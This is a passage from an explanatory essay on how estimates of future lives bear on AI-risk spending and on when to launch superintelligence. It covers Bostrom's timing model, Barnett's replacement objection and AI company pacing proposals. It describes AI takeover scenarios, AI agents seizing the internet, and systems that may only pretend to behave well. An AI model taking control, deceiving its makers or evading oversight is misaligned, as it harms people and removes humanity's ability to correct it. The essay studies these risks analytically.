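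Kent applies the same questions to his own proposal for a larger research programme on physics beyond quantum theory. He gives a 1% credence to one route by which such physics could make computers much more powerful in the medium term. Even if his credences were 1,000 times too high, he argues, the probability multiplied by the impact would still be large enough to justify supporting the research, provided that Pascal's mugging gives us no reason to discount the impact very substantially. He also says he has no definitive answers to his questions about rival hypotheses.

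## How are the figures used in arguments about AI risk?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than any human might take control of the world and use it for goals that nobody intended, putting the 10^58 future lives at stake. By that figure, lowering the chance of a takeover by 10^-50 would save a hundred million lives in expectation. But most people who worry about AI put the risk at a few per cent or more, and at that level the argument holds even with far fewer lives.

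### What does $100 of AI safety work buy?

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next hundred years. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove 1% of that risk. The money would then lower the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or 10^-5. Since $1 billion is ten million lots of $100, each $100 would lower it by 10^-12.

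| Expected future lives | Value of $100, in lives saved | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as good |
| 10^18 (low) | 1 million | 40 million times |
| 10^14 (restricted) | 100 | 4,000 times |

AI is the only one of their examples that is clearly more cost-effective than bednets on the restricted estimate. At this price, AI safety work would match bednets even if only 25 billion lives were at stake. Geruso and Spears project about that many further births if the whole world settles at the American fertility rate. The result therefore holds for almost any pessimistic estimate of the number of future lives, and the remaining doubt is mainly about the calculation's other two inputs.

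Both inputs are judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They based the 0.1% on surveys of experts, choosing a much lower number than the surveys gave to be safe. They give no source for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. But on the restricted estimate, the money would still do as much good as spending it on bednets if it prevented only one catastrophe in 400,000.

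Greaves and MacAskill also say that their argument depends crucially on the neglect of AI safety. In 2021, the only major foundation with a focus on the subject was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects.

### How large do experts think the risk is?

The 0.1% figure draws on a 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes and a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, both of which gave a median of 5%. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, gives later estimates.

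| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2021 | More than 10% | The same, before 2070 |
| Median machine learning researcher, 2022 | 5% | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of human control |

Ord gets his 10% by multiplying two estimates, a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Shulman and Thornley put the risk at close to 10% too. They also mention a reason to distrust the surveys: researchers in the 2018 one gave implausibly different answers when the wording of the questions changed slightly.

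Opinions outside the table differ far more. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), regard doom as almost certain. At the other extreme, a commenter on the EA Forum in 2026 put the chance of human extinction from any cause within ten years at 10^-7.

The estimates in the table are also old for such a fast-moving field. The 2022 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Shulman and Thornley report that in 2022 AI had already exceeded forecasters' 90% confidence ranges on two of four benchmarks, less than a year after the forecasts were made.

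The size of the future matters most to people who think the risk is low. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. On that assumption, the table shows how high the risk must be for the money to do as much good as bednets, which would save 250,000 lives for the same sum.

| Lives counted | Risk at which AI safety work matches bednets |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | 0.3% |
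| 10^14 | 1 in 4 million |
| 10^18 | 1 in 40 billion |
| 10^24 | 1 in 40 quadrillion |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% can justify spending to reduce it without counting future generations, but if the risk is one in a million, the case for spending depends entirely on future lives.

### The case from present lives

A 1% risk of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as die worldwide from all causes in fifteen months. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend heavily to prevent such catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

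They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and take estimates for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

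Shulman and Thornley estimate that a programme against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five billion deaths would be at least five ninths of the world's population, so the programme would save an average of about 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million American lives, or roughly 180,000. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the programme's cost.

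These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The cut in risk is again a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Nobody can check that claim, though it seems modest. The programme would fail their cautious test if it cut risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Most of the budget goes on pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes on AI safety. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by 1 in 65,000.

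This cost-benefit test is much easier to pass than a comparison with bednets. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents five million deaths worldwide on average, at $80,000 each, which is twenty times the cost of saving a life from malaria with bednets. The cost-benefit case therefore shows that a rich country spends too little on protecting its own citizens, but not that a donor who can give anywhere should choose this programme.

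Shulman and Thornley think a democracy can't use the argument from future lives, because voters would reject a government that followed it consistently. If the loss of future generations would outweigh everything else, the government should also pay researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, build sealed colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" still gives the far future a role. Refuges where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive today, so counting only present lives gives little reason to build them. But many people care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and cost-benefit analysis can include what they would pay for it. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each a year, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year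 on refuges. One survey suggests that this concern is easy to prompt. The share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that leaves a few survivors, rose from 23% to 50% when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they imagined a much better future.

Concern for the far future would also move some money from reducing the risk of nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

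Shulman and Thornley expect further spending to achieve little, because precautions overlap. Suppose a dangerous engineered disease has a 10% chance of getting loose and then a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other as well cuts it by only another quarter of a point. They conclude that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future.

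"Almost as much" won't satisfy someone who takes the estimates of future lives literally. On an estimate of 10^14 future lives, if the stricter policy cut the risk by another hundredth of a percentage point, that would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley answer that a policy citizens reject won't last, and that people who care about the far future should respect what their fellow citizens want.

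### If AI systems take humanity's place

The calculations so far treat an AI catastrophe like an asteroid impact that leaves no future lives to count. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI takeover need not make the future population smaller. In the usual story, the AI goes on to settle other star systems in pursuit of its own goals. It would have use for an enormous workforce, whose members might be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a trillion lives for $100 therefore measures value rather than population. It assumes that a catastrophe would be as bad as extinction, even though the number of minds might not fall.

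Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects to the argument that AI should be developed cautiously to protect future lives. An asteroid would leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but he argues that the universe wouldn't lose the 10^23 or more lives in Bostrom's argument. The danger to eight billion people then has to be weighed against what AI could do for the same people, and an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure ageing.

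Barnett would accept a year's delay in AI if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade's delay for a one-point reduction, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. His figure is too high, since about 620 million people would die in ten years at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day. That is still far more than the 80 million expected deaths that a one-point reduction would prevent in a population of eight billion. A ten-point reduction would prevent 800 million expected deaths, compared with the 62 million people who die in a year. If every death counts equally and AI would have prevented all the deaths during the delay, a one-point reduction justifies a delay of about fifteen months.

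Bostrom's 2003 reasoning justifies a delay of at least ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, a million times the ten years that Barnett rejects. The two disagree about whether future lives would be lost if AI took over, not about how many the universe could hold.

One commenter, Denkenberger, replied that the objection works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. If 10^23 lives are at stake, a difference of one part in twelve trillion is worth eight billion lives. Most people think the AI future would be worse and some think it would be better, but hardly anyone would expect their values to match to thirteen digits.

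Barnett answered that preventing a takeover wouldn't keep humans in charge for billions of years. If humanity will eventually lose control anyway, prevention only extends human control for a time that is short on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger replied that this argument requires near-certainty that humanity will eventually lose control. Even if the chance of that is 99.9999999%, multiplying the remaining chance by 10^23 lives gives 10^14 expected lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply depends on a one-in-a-billion possibility and on the assumption that avoiding a takeover now makes lasting human control more likely.

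Another reply is that AI successors might not be conscious, in which case they could fill the galaxy without anyone to enjoy it. Barnett thinks this reply is confused because it gives biological matter a special quality without any reason. Nearly all of the 10^58 lives are digital minds, so a person who uses that number can't also dismiss AI successors merely for being digital. They would have to explain why emulated humans would have experiences and the machines that replaced us would not. Someone who doubts that any computer can be conscious avoids this inconsistency but has to use the smaller biological estimates.

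AI successors wouldn't be equivalent to us just because they were conscious. One commenter suggested that AI minds might exist only in brief episodes, feel little except distress, or form a single enormous mind. It is unclear how to convert such beings into a number of lives.

AI could also cause the loss that Bostrom had in mind if people used it to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could operate without humans. The power stations would stop, and the AI systems would then shut down for lack of electricity.

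Besides making the replacement objection, Barnett bases his conclusion on the view that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. He also thinks delay would hardly lower the risk, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through widespread use rather than through pauses. He sees no empirical reason to suspect that present systems are only pretending to behave well. The comparison with aeroplanes is weak because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, as engineers learn from crashes. If AI's long-run effects are too hard to foresee, its medical benefits shouldn't count as certain either. One commenter noted that a new drug takes at least seven years to reach patients even if a computer designs it instantly.

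### When to launch superintelligence

In 2026, Bostrom reached conclusions close to Barnett's without using the replacement objection. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who already exist, he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. The operation gets safer as surgeons learn more, but the patient may die while waiting.

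The model needs four numbers. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate a of 1/40. If it succeeds, the rate falls to b, which is 1/1,400. The launch would kill everyone with probability p if it happened today, and safety research shrinks that probability at a continuous rate r. A person's expected years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are:

(1 − e^(−at))/a + e^(−at) × (1 − p × e^(−rt))/b

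The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the rate of change to zero shows when to stop waiting, which is when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(a − b)/(a + r)

The starting risk doesn't appear in this threshold. It affects how long people should wait, but not how much danger they should accept at the end. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula says to launch once the chance of killing everyone is down to 19%. If it removes half each year, the threshold is 3.4%. These are the waiting times that follow:

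| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is great and research is neither so fast that it will soon be done nor so slow that waiting achieves too little.

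Bostrom then adds factors that change how long people should wait before launching. If they care less about distant years, they should usually wait longer, because the centuries they stand to gain count for less. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, people should launch sooner. Aversion to risk lengthens the wait moderately. Giving extra weight to the interests of people who are old, ill or poor shortens it, because they have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.

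A more elaborate version separates the years before superintelligence is technically possible from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can examine it directly. The best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full use.

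The results depend heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If the only options were launching now or never, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33% if a successful launch raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400. With a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the same change would lengthen the best wait from eight months to about eleven years.

The death rate assumed in the simple model also makes the best delay shorter. A constant rate of 1 in 40 a year would kill 200 million people annually, three times the number implied by the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites. Real deaths come mostly in old age, so fewer people die during a short delay than the simple model implies. With the actual rate, which is just under 0.8% a year and would rise slowly as the present population aged, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. But in his more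 elaborate version, with a 3% discount rate and rapid early progress on safety, Bostrom finds that a large fall in the death rate lengthens the pauses only modestly.

He acknowledges that the paper leaves out future generations, digital minds with moral status, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation, and he considers at least some of these important. He also acknowledges that it assumes someone can choose the launch date, when no one has that control, and that a badly managed pause could push research into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. He concludes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

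Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will remember the advice to move quickly, while Bostrom can say it only followed from one set of assumptions. Häggström also objects that the model adds up years of life and leaves out what people want. In his view, many people alive today care whether humanity has descendants, and most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in return for a serious risk that everyone dies. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

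The point about consent weakens the comparison with surgery, because a patient chooses the operation and risks one life, while a company that launches superintelligence decides on its own to risk eight billion. But Häggström is wary of basing policy on the astronomical figures instead. In a 2016 book, he said he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took literally Bostrom's claim that a risk reduction of 10^-8 is worth a hundred million lives.

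### Whose lives count?

Barnett's objection and Bostrom's model show how much the conclusion depends on whose lives we count. The table below varies only that, for a launch that would have a 20% chance of killing everyone today and becomes 10% safer each year. For future generations, waiting stops being worthwhile when another year's gain in safety is smaller than the share of the future lost in that year.

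| Whose lives count | Acceptable risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom's model) | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity's future generations, over a million years | 1 in 100,000 | 95 years |
| The same, over a billion years | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |
| All minds equally, including AI systems that replace us | Any | None |

The last row combines the replacement objection with total utilitarianism. If AI successors would settle space anyway and their lives are worth as much as ours, the loss from human extinction is only eight billion lives. By Bostrom's estimate for digital minds, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^29 lives. A total utilitarian who used the largest estimates would then favour launching the AI at once, however dangerous it was for humans. Barnett doesn't argue this; he bases his case on people alive today and says that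 forecasts over billions of years deserve little weight.

The number of stars, the energy from each and the computing power that a mind needs don't affect any row, because they cancel as in Bostrom's trade-off between speed and safety. Making the future a thousand times longer adds only 65 years to the wait. Other dangers matter more, since a 0.1% chance each year of humanity dying out from some other cause would cut the wait for future generations to about 29 years. All these waits assume that research can keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year, which Bostrom doubts.

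In the spending calculation, the number of lives doesn't cancel out, and the choice of whom to count makes a larger difference than any of the physical factors. Going from the eight billion people alive today to 10^58 future lives raises the value of spending $100 by 48 orders of magnitude. The most uncertain factor in the estimates, the gain from waiting for a colder universe, has a range of 30 orders of magnitude. Astronomers and engineers may eventually narrow the physical factors, but they can't determine by measurement whether people who don't yet exist should count.

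### What the AI companies say

In late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits on the pace of AI, citing reasons that mostly concern people alive now.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then lists the dangers of losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, traces Amodei's essay to a hack of the company Hugging Face, for which Downes holds OpenAI responsible. He quotes Amodei's worry that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

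*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, again opens with medicine and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its makers intend, and guard it better against theft. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists similarly practical principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

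On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. OpenAI bases the proposal on human empowerment, freedom and "humanity's control over its own future". These reasons come closer to a concern for later generations than any Amodei gives, but they don't depend on how many people will live, and they would apply just as well if AI successors kept the number of minds the same.

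None of these reasons relies on an estimate of future lives, and justifying a six-week delay doesn't require one. About seven million people die in six weeks. Even if the delay held back technology that would have saved them all, which a pause at one company would not, it would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk to the eight billion people now alive by a tenth of a percentage point. If future generations count too, and humanity lasts another billion years, a reduction of about one in nine billion would be enough.
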